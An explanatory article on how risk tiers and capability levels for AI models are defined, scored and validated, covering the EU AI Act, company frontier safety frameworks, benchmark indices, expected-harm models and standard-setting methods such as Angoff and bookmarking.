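# Choosing and validating risk tiers and capability levels for AI models

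## What risk tiers and capability levels are

Risk tiers and capability levels are ordered categories that companies, regulators and independent evaluators use to decide which safeguards an AI model, or a product built on one, needs. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with safeguards chosen in advance. A capability level is a category of what a model can do, regardless of the harm that follows. A scheme is a complete set of tiers or levels, together with the rules for assigning models to them. A boundary is the line between two neighbouring categories, and can be a number on a scale or a condition in words.

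Many of the schemes in use go back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen technology companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context, provided that it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. The schemes that followed do not all classify the same thing.

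### Why anyone cuts a scale into categories

Capability and risk both vary by degree. One model may be slightly better than another at finding software flaws, and presumably slightly more likely to be used in a serious attack. Grouping models into a few tiers discards some of this information, because models in the same tier are treated alike even when they differ considerably. Two nearly identical models can also be treated differently because a boundary falls between them.

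People accept this loss partly because the decisions that follow have only a few options. A company releases a model or holds it back, and it cannot design separate protections for every possible test score. With a few categories, it can prepare in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that developers forecast a model's tier before training starts, based on the computing power, data and design they will use. They can then protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft from the first day of training, and begin work on later safeguards before anyone needs them.

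Categories are also easier than scores for non-specialists to understand. A minister or a journalist can use the news that a model has reached the top level of a published scheme, but can do very little with percentages from a dozen technical tests. Caputo and colleagues think that public tiers would show people how much risk they are accepting from AI and bring the debate over how much is too much into the open.

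The most important reason to decide beforehand which test results would require action is that a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong motive to judge its results tolerable. Older branches of risk management routinely work in this order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a sequence in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares its analysis with them. Such criteria may not bind an AI company firmly, since the companies mostly write their own schemes and can rewrite them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its scheme while its models were nearing or crossing the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A rewrite need not loosen a scheme, but a company's commitment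 is weaker if it can revise the scheme after seeing the results than if somebody else controls it.

### Uses, capabilities and expected harms

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use much more than by their technology. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) interpret the Act as having three risk levels. It prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, imposes mandatory requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems essentially unregulated. The European Commission also refers to "limited risk", but legal scholars have argued that this is not a separate level. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses, such as helping judges interpret the law. For example, the Act prohibits employers from using software to infer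 their staff's emotions from behaviour, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues classify these permitted uses as high-risk.

OpenAI sorts models by capability. The current published version of its scheme, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two levels. A model reaches High when its abilities would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when they would open a new route to such harm without ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards in place, and it must also keep suitable security during development. For a Critical model, the safeguards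 must cover development too, even if OpenAI never plans a release, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

The boundaries between these levels are written descriptions of what a model can do. In biology, a model is High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if, among other possibilities, it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. One boundary also contains a number. A model is Critical in AI research if, for several months running, it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth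 of the time it took in 2024.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also sort models by what they can do. Google DeepMind calls its boundaries critical capability levels. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Raman and colleagues found that the three companies roughly agree on which abilities to monitor, mainly those relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action. But each company defines its own boundaries, so a level in one scheme doesn't automatically correspond to a level in another.

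Similar labels can also classify different things. OpenAI uses "High" to describe a model's abilities, while European law uses "high-risk" to describe a use. A mediocre program that screens job applicants could well be high-risk under European law, even though its abilities fall far short of OpenAI's High level.

Caputo and colleagues propose sorting models and systems by expected harm, as engineers in nuclear power and aviation tend to do. Each tier would be defined as "an X per cent chance of Y harm", with Y measured in lives or money, so very different dangers could share a tier. In their illustration, an 85 per cent chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 per cent chance of the first and a 5 per cent chance of the second might both be unacceptable. They expect the method to suit cybersecurity best, because incident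 reports already exist there and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where harm can't be quantified, they would use a set of worked-out scenarios, and they would rely on capability alone only if scenarios fail as well. Their memo is groundwork for a standard rather than a finished scheme. A related idea has entered European practice through the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which commits its signatories to define risk tiers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

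### The same skill, different risk

OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026 illustrates the difference between capability and risk. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, and it still rates the model Critical. The rating can stay the same because it describes what Astra is capable of, while the safeguards affect what other people can get it to do.

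A model's risk tier can change while its capability level stays the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year to use a model for break-ins, that half the attempts succeed if the model helps, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. If safeguards block 99% of attempts, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $5 million. If thieves copy the weights and run the model without safeguards, the expected harm is $500 million. If defenders have meanwhile used the same capability to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so that only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the expected harm from the stolen model is $50 million. A capability test would give the same level in all three cases, but a scheme with boundaries at $10 million and $100 million would put the model in a different risk tier each time.

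A model's risk tier can therefore change even when the model itself does not. Caputo and colleagues write that an old model could move into a higher tier if, for example, a skilled new group of attackers emerged or someone discovered a new jailbreak (a way to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). In their scheme, safeguards can lower a model's tier only if they work. If attackers can remove or circumvent them, an extremely capable model may still belong in the unacceptable tier.

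Company schemes take these circumstances into account, but not in the level itself. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model before and after mitigation, and the second rating was close to a risk tier. The company now assigns a level by capability and then judges the safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes that judgement for each stage of a model's life, from training in a sealed environment to public release. At every stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it has.

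Capability levels also depend partly on circumstances. OpenAI's biological High level compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its cyber levels refer to "reasonably hardened" targets, a phrase whose meaning will change as defences improve. These levels describe ability against a fixed background, but whoever applies the scheme must partly judge what that background is.

Most companies grade AI models by ability rather than by harm, largely because ability is easier to measure. Testers can give a model a set of tasks and count its successes without having to guess how many terrorists will try to use it. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but list three limitations: a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, it can miss risks in a model with uneven strengths, and it leaves out how much harm would follow if safeguards failed. Raman and colleagues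 call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They also report the opposing case, made by Koessler and colleagues in 2024, for defining thresholds primarily by the likelihood and impact of harm. For rare or novel catastrophes, however, estimates of likelihood and impact rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range of plausible values, which makes it hard to set a single cutoff.

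Neither approach is better in principle. A risk tier based on expected harm addresses the right quantity, but it may be impossible to assign with any confidence. A capability level is easier to assign, but its usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the harm that can't be measured directly, which has to be checked empirically.

### Scores, outcomes and two ways to be right

Checking a scheme requires distinguishing the measurement used to assign tiers from the events that follow. The underlying score is the continuous measurement that a scheme divides into tiers. One such score comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one of these exercises in August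 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. OpenAI responded by preparing as though each new model could reach High. But OpenAI defines the boundary of High in terms of automated attacks and gives no percentage, so a person still had to decide which level a score of 76 per cent indicated.

Capability levels may come to be set more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the industry agree on successive capability thresholds and that a developer show sufficient safeguards before it passes each one. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges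 that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch.

An outcome is a later or independent result used to check the tiers, such as a real incident or success in a realistic trial that played no part in assigning the tier. Without an outcome to check against, a scheme can be consistent without its tiers matching any real difference in risk or capability.

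Once outcomes are known, a scheme can be judged on its predictive accuracy and its separation. Predictive accuracy is how well tier membership forecasts outcomes across all cases. Separation is how much cases within a tier resemble one another and differ from those in adjacent tiers. The two often rise and fall together.

Risk tiers can predict incidents well overall even when the data show no clear difference in risk between two adjacent tiers. In a hypothetical scheme, four tiers contain a hundred systems each, which is far more data than anyone has on the most advanced models. Over a year, 2 systems in the lowest tier cause an incident, compared with 20 in the second, 21 in the third and 70 in the highest. Someone who knew only a system's tier could forecast incidents quite well, because the top and bottom tiers differ so much. But chance alone could easily produce the one-incident difference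 between the second and third tiers, and a developer whose system moves from the second to the third must still pay for stricter safeguards and perhaps postpone a release.

A scheme can predict well overall and still contain two tiers that mean the same thing. In this scheme, that flaw matters little to an insurer who wants to know how many incidents to expect from the whole collection, but it is a problem for the developer and for a regulator who has told the public that the third tier is more dangerous than the second. Whoever chooses between schemes must decide whether to judge them by their forecasts or by how distinct their tiers are.

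## Turning test results into a position on a scale

A test of an AI model produces a list of successes and failures, which evaluators must condense into a score before they can place the model in a tier. Different methods can produce different scores from the same results. Some measure how hard a task the model can manage, while others place it on a common index with other models or estimate how much harm it could lead to. If a scheme covers several abilities or hazards, its designers also need a rule for combining the scores.

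### Success curves

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a 2025 article by the AI security company Irregular, describes a method based on task difficulty. Evaluators sort their tasks from easy to hard and run each one several times, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. They then plot the share of successful attempts at each difficulty. The curve usually stays near 100 per cent for easy tasks, drops through a middle range and ends near zero. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10 per cent. That level is a point on a continuous scale, which someone still has to divide into tiers.

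The choice of rate can change which of two models appears more capable. The success rates below are invented, and the crossings are based on straight lines between neighbouring points.

| Task difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Crosses 50% at | Crosses 10% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 70% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% | 5% | 0% | 4.2 | 4.9 |

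Model B ranks higher at a 50 per cent success rate because it is more reliable on tasks of medium difficulty, while Model A ranks higher at 10 per cent because it occasionally solves harder ones. Only Model A would cross a boundary at difficulty 5 if the evaluators used the 10 per cent rate, and only Model B would cross one at difficulty 4 if they used the 50 per cent rate.

Which success rate to use depends on the threat. A low rate suits an attacker who can retry without penalty, because they need only an occasional success. With a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a single failure would alert the defenders, a rate of 50 per cent or more is a better guide to the danger. Evaluators should choose the rate before they see the curve, because choosing it afterwards would let them move Model A by almost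 two steps of difficulty.

Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to a single number loses detail, but points out that decisions often require one. The number also depends on the difficulty scale. If the tasks at difficulty 5 are no harder than those at 4, a crossing at 5.5 overstates the model's capability. Evaluators therefore need some independent basis for calling one task harder than another. The ADeLe method, for instance, rates the demands a task places on each of several abilities.

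### A common index

A success curve can compare models only if they attempt tasks on the same difficulty scale. In practice, developers test their models on different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions), and a benchmark stops being useful for comparison once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one scale. The team, from the research institute Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

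score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, α, controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number x into a share between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent.

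The team estimates C at 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts σ(3 × 0.65), or 88 per cent, for GPT-5 and σ(3 × −0.40), or 23 per cent, for GPT-4. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it predicts 93 and 83 per cent. The same gap in capability produces a much smaller difference in scores on the easier benchmark, so a boundary set as a score on one benchmark can't be carried over to another.

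A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The overlap between models and benchmarks lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. To fix the scale, the team sets the difficulty (D) of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope (α) at 1. A regulator therefore can't interpret a boundary at 2.5 on this index until someone shows what models at 2.5 can do.

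Ho and colleagues connect the index to time horizons, a measure used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it reaches a set success rate. The index correlates strongly with the logarithm of this horizon (R² is 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and each additional unit of C corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

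The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. The team says this isn't true, but adopts the assumption because it is the simplest one to try. It works fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual results across benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some models depart from their predictions in a consistent direction. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

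Such departures matter little for tracking the general pace of progress, but they matter more for a scheme that assigns cybersecurity tiers, because a general index would place a model that is unusually good at code too low. The index is also least certain at the top of the scale, where a safety scheme most needs it because the boundaries of the highest tiers would lie there. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the team thinks it has probably overestimated their difficulty.

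Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators can't avoid assumptions of this kind and should state them. In their view, a test score is evidence of capability only under a theory of what capability is. Someone who reports the average number of correct answers assumes that every question is equally informative. The S-shaped equation comes from a different theory, item response theory, which designers of school and university tests use to account for differences between questions. Under that theory, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions.

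Other theories treat capability as a set of separate skills. A task may require every skill on a list or just one of them, and this can determine which of two models does better. Suppose one model succeeds at three skills 90, 90 and 0 per cent of the time, and another succeeds at each of them 60 per cent of the time, so both average 60 per cent. Suppose also that success at one skill doesn't affect success at the others. If a break-in requires all three skills, the first model never succeeds and the second succeeds 22 per cent of the time. If any one skill is enough, the first model succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the second 94 per cent.

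Jo and Wilson warn that all of these theories came from the study of people. Researchers can often treat people's mistakes as random, but an AI model's mistakes can depend systematically on the question's wording. Jo and Wilson don't claim that one theory is best for every test, and a simple index can still be useful. But a safety scheme needs to show that its theory fits the threat. An average over skills, for example, is a poor fit for an attack with several necessary steps.

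### Expected harm

Assigning a tier based on expected harm requires estimating both likelihood and severity. For most AI threats, nobody can observe the likelihood directly, so analysts break the path from the model to the harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step, given that the previous ones have happened.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI companies' cyber thresholds for generally working as yes-or-no cutoffs, and proposes replacing these with probabilities from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable affects the chances of another. Analysts fill in the probabilities from tests, past incidents and expert judgement. When they add new evidence about one node, a standard calculation updates the rest.

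Their test case is phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. A toy version with invented numbers needs only a few nodes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model's phishing emails are as good as an expert's. An expert-quality email persuades 10 per cent of targets, and an ordinary one 2 per cent. The overall chance of getting a target's password is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 4.4 per cent. If one stolen password in twenty leads to a breach that costs $2 million, the expected harm is $4,400 per target.

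If further testing raises the chance of expert-quality emails to 80 per cent, the chance of obtaining a password rises to 8.4 per cent and the expected harm to $8,400 per target. A scheme with a boundary at $5,000 per target would then move the model up a tier, and anyone who disagreed could see which estimate had caused the change. An email's success is also evidence of its quality. Under the original estimates, if an email obtains a password, the chance that it was of expert quality rises from 30 to 68 per cent.

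Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues would treat each expert's estimate as though it came from a sample of a certain size. If an expert put the success rate of an email at 10 per cent, with a weight of 20 cases, the estimate would count as 2 successes in 20. A field trial with 16 successes in 80 would then make the combined figure 18 in 100. The expert's estimate has less influence as real data accumulate.

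The method makes assumptions visible, but they may still be wrong. In the phishing example, if the chance of obtaining a password, the chance of a breach and the cost of a breach could each be anywhere between half and twice the stated figure, the expected harm could be anywhere from $550 to $35,200. A longer chain of steps would widen the range. Jackson and colleagues present their work as a path towards quantitative thresholds and don't propose a definitive one. The estimates can improve quickly for phishing, because attacks are frequent and people record the losses, but not for a novel biological weapon.

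### Averages, maximums and weighted sums

Most schemes use more than one property of a model or system. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but an average can hide a serious hazard. If a system scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3, the worst possible score, on the twelfth, its average is 14 ÷ 12, or 1.17. The table compares this system with two others, using average scores of 1.5 and 2.5 as the boundaries between low, medium and high.

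| Scores on twelve dimensions | Average | Tier by average | Tier by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven 1s and one 3 | 1.17 | Low | High |
| Ten 1s and two 2s | 1.17 | Low | Medium |
| Twelve 2s | 2.00 | Medium | Medium |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents a scheme designed to prevent a low average from hiding a single high score. It covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Users score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and whether people can undo its actions. The scheme averages the scores, but a single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, as does full autonomy. In one of the paper's examples, a system that advises human decision-makers averages only 1.42 but lands in the highest tier because it handles regulated data.

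The average score in ARC has no effect on the tier. An agent can average more than 1 only if it scores at least 2 on something, and one score of 2 already puts it in the medium tier. So ARC in effect sets the tier by the agent's highest score, with a separate adjustment for autonomy. This makes it strict, and none of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues use as illustrations is low-risk. Four are high-risk and three are medium-risk. Even a tool that suggests the next line of code is medium-risk, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

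Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive, and mention that Britain's National Health Service has benefited from voice technology with high-risk features, but reply that identifying the danger early allows developers to build protections around it. Their argument is convincing where one property is enough to cause serious harm, but weaker for a property such as long-term memory, which may be harmless in an agent that can do very little.

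Under a maximum rule, one wrong score can also change the tier. For example, the ARC paper describes transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but gives them a 1 for the authority to act, which its scoring guide reserves for systems that only read or advise. The guide gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Changing the 1 to a 3 would move transaction agents from medium to high risk, whatever the other eleven scores were.

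Such errors are more likely to matter when a system is rated on more dimensions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers that determine who may use a system, from open access for education to vetted access for the most powerful models. They rate each system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the field where people use it, and purpose and demonstrated safety. They then assign it the highest tier it reaches on any axis. A developer can't lower the tier by declaring that a powerful system is for education, and missing evidence of safety can raise the tier provisionally.

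Suppose a system's tier is set by its highest rating on any of four axes, and each axis has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly receiving the top rating. A system that belongs in a lower tier would then be placed in the top one 19 per cent of the time. With twelve axes, as in ARC, the figure would be 46 per cent. Using the highest rating is still reasonable if missing a dangerous system is far worse than overprotecting a safe one, but evaluators should repeat the measurement that determined the tier before anyone acts on it.

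Weighted sums are a compromise between these rules. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) uses one to score 29 groups of AI weaknesses drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 0 to 5, and uses a curve to convert the product to a severity value between 0 and 1. Severity makes up 35 per cent of the final score. The rest comes from five features of the setting, such as legal oversight and the risk that remains after safeguards. Scores below 0.30 are Minimal, and higher tiers begin at 0.30 (Low), 0.50 (Moderate), 0.70 (High) and 0.85 (Critical).

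For a general-purpose chatbot, the five features add 0.44 to the score of every weakness. A weakness with a likelihood of zero is therefore rated Low, and one with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.77, which is High. This means that two of the five tiers, Minimal and Critical, can never apply to the chatbot. With the default values for a medical diagnostic assistant, a weakness with a likelihood of zero scores 0.56, which is higher than the chatbot's score of 0.54 for having no audit trail.

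A floor above zero is defensible because Muhammad and colleagues base likelihood on how often a problem appears in incident reports, and a likelihood rating of zero can still mean a few reported cases. But the floor comes from adding the setting to the severity. An expected-harm calculation would multiply them, so an event that couldn't happen would contribute nothing in any setting.

The severity curve is meant to make the most severe combinations of likelihood and impact stand out, but it flattens towards the top, so the scheme distinguishes least between the most severe weaknesses. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

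### Conditions that must hold together

Averages, maximums and weighted sums all treat a system's properties separately, but in many threats the danger comes from a particular combination of them. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the potential for significant harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) recommends using high general capability and poor results on safety benchmarks as two triggers for identifying these models. Safety benchmarks test whether a model produces dangerous material or behaves harmfully. Vanschoren wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

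The second trigger is meant to catch models that are below the frontier but still readily help with, for example, cyberattacks. Vanschoren calls for a "combination" of the triggers but doesn't specify whether a model must meet both. Requiring both would be risky, because an extremely capable model that refuses every harmful request would not qualify, even though attackers can sometimes get around a model's refusals. Under the Act, high-impact capabilities are sufficient by themselves.

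To save money, Vanschoren would apply the tests in two steps. Every model would first be given cheap tests of general capability, together with checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised concerns in those checks or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would go on to the expensive safety benchmarks. This is a sensible use of limited resources, but a model with modest general ability that is unusually strong at chemistry could be exempt from the benchmark on chemical weapons, even though such models are the main reason for having safety benchmarks.

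Irregular handles combinations more directly. For each threat, analysts list the sets of abilities that would be enough to carry it out, with a minimum level for each ability. A model poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one set. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. If a model can only write deceptive emails to chosen victims, that ability is irrelevant to the threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model can also exploit software flaws and move from one machine to the next.

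Suppose the attack requires at least level 3 in both exploiting flaws and moving between machines. One model has level 5 in writing deceptive emails and level 1 in the other two abilities. A second has level 1 in writing deceptive emails and level 3 in the other two. Both average 2.3, and scoring each model by its highest level ranks the first above the second, but only the second can carry out the attack. The first model may still be dangerous if the analysts' list omits a route that relies on deceptive emails, or if a human accomplice can supply the missing skills.

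## Choosing the number of tiers and the boundaries

A score can rank models, but designers still have to decide what score is too high. Each way of drawing the boundaries between tiers rests on a different assumption about what the score means. The number of boundaries depends mainly on how many different responses designers are prepared to make.

### Starting from the threat

The most direct method is to set the boundary at the capability a model would need to make a particular attack feasible. Developers often look for a bottleneck, a step that defeats most would-be attackers. If experts believe a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, the developer can test whether a model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures. A model that doesn't remove the bottleneck stays below the boundary, even if it has extensive biological knowledge.

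The experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, or the model may give attackers a way around it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more expensive test that doesn't depend on any single step. Novices attempt a simulation of a long section of the attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare their success rates. For example, if 4 of 40 novices succeeded without the model and 12 of 40 with it, the model would have raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent. Whether an increase of 20 percentage points is too much depends on how many people would attempt a real attack and how much damage a successful one would do.

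*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies first state the greatest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then work back to a capability. Suppose a company accepts a 1 per cent chance per year of a certain disaster. The boundary is the capability at which a model without safeguards would produce that chance. Above the boundary, safeguards must bring the risk back down to 1 per cent, so if a model without them would carry a 10 per cent chance per year, they must remove nine-tenths of the risk.

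Few companies publish enough information for anyone to repeat this calculation. Stelling and colleagues scored the published schemes of twelve AI companies, and none reached 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. The scoring is partly subjective and covers only what companies have written down, but a company that hasn't stated a tolerance can't show that its boundary is in the right place.

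A boundary should also lie below the point where danger is expected to begin. As OpenAI points out, users may later find better tools and techniques than the testers had, and so get more out of a model. The model may also improve before the next test. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks, and testers think it could gain 10 points before they test it again, they should act at 50 per cent. If they test more often, the margin can be smaller.

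### Comparisons with people

Many capability levels refer to the kind of person a model can help or replace. OpenAI's biological levels distinguish between help for novices and help for experts. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in AI research if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. These boundaries have an advantage over test scores because most readers can picture them.

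Defining tiers by comparison with people assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. A human expert can usually do whatever a novice can, but an AI model may answer questions that most specialists get wrong and then fail at something a trainee finds easy. An "expert level" result on one test is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it would be of a person's.

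The result also depends on which people the testers choose. Tired volunteers with an hour will set a lower "expert" score than motivated specialists with a week. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe their human participants, how they recruited them and how the human test differed from the model's. They note that developers sometimes claim a model is "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

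Working time offers a finer scale than job titles. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an illustrative cyber tier that begins when a model can solve, with a 50% success rate, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The tier is meant to capture models that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than the cost of hiring experts. Testers can check the eight-hour condition, but they need separate evidence that models meeting it can carry out such attacks at that cost. METR doesn't claim that its tiers are the right ones.

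### Asking experts to judge each task

Examiners face a similar problem when they decide what score earns a medical licence or a school certificate. One standard solution is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, the American psychometrician who described it in 1971. A panel first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would get each question right. Each judge's estimates add up to the candidate's expected score, and the average across judges becomes the pass mark. Panels usually discuss their differences, look at how real candidates performed and then estimate again.

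For an AI scheme, the borderline candidate would be a model just capable enough to need stricter safeguards. The table gives hypothetical estimates from three judges for a four-task test.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Judge 3 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 2.7 |

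The average is 2.3, so a model must complete at least three tasks to cross the boundary. If Judge 2 had been the only judge, two tasks would have been enough.

The bookmark method requires less work from the judges. Organisers use earlier results to arrange the tasks from easiest to hardest. Each judge goes through the list in order and bookmarks the last task that a borderline model would complete at least two times in three. The organisers then calculate the capability at which a model would have a two-thirds chance of completing that task, and usually take the median across judges.

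In the S-shaped equation that Ho and colleagues use for their common index, with a slope of 1, a model has a two-thirds chance of succeeding at a task when its capability is 0.69 above the task's difficulty. A bookmark at a task of difficulty 2 therefore gives a boundary of 2.69. The same bookmark would have given 2.00 if the organisers had asked about an even chance, and 3.39 if they had asked about a four-in-five chance. Judges are supposed to move their bookmarks when the question changes, but if they don't move them far enough, the boundary will depend on which success rate the organisers chose.

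Both methods leave a record of who judged what, so others can challenge the judgments. But they depend on judges being able to imagine the borderline case. Teachers have taught hundreds of borderline pupils, whereas nobody has seen many models that were only just able to help with a biological weapon. Models' abilities are also uneven, which makes their performance on each task harder to guess. A panel could therefore agree closely on a boundary and still be wrong about the danger.

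### Reference models and gaps in the data

Designers can compare each model with a familiar one instead of defining danger in absolute terms. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this in AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to hazardous prompts. The reference in version 1.0, released in December 2024, comes from small, openly available models. The right-hand column of the table is based on an assumed rate of 2 per cent unsafe answers for the reference.

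| Grade | Unsafe answers compared with the reference | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Above 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Fixed goal, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |

Relative grades are easy to calculate and account for differences in difficulty between sets of prompts. But they rely on the reference itself being acceptable, and they change when the reference changes. If MLCommons adopted a reference with a rate of 1 per cent, a chatbot with a rate of 2 per cent would fall from Good to Fair without having changed.

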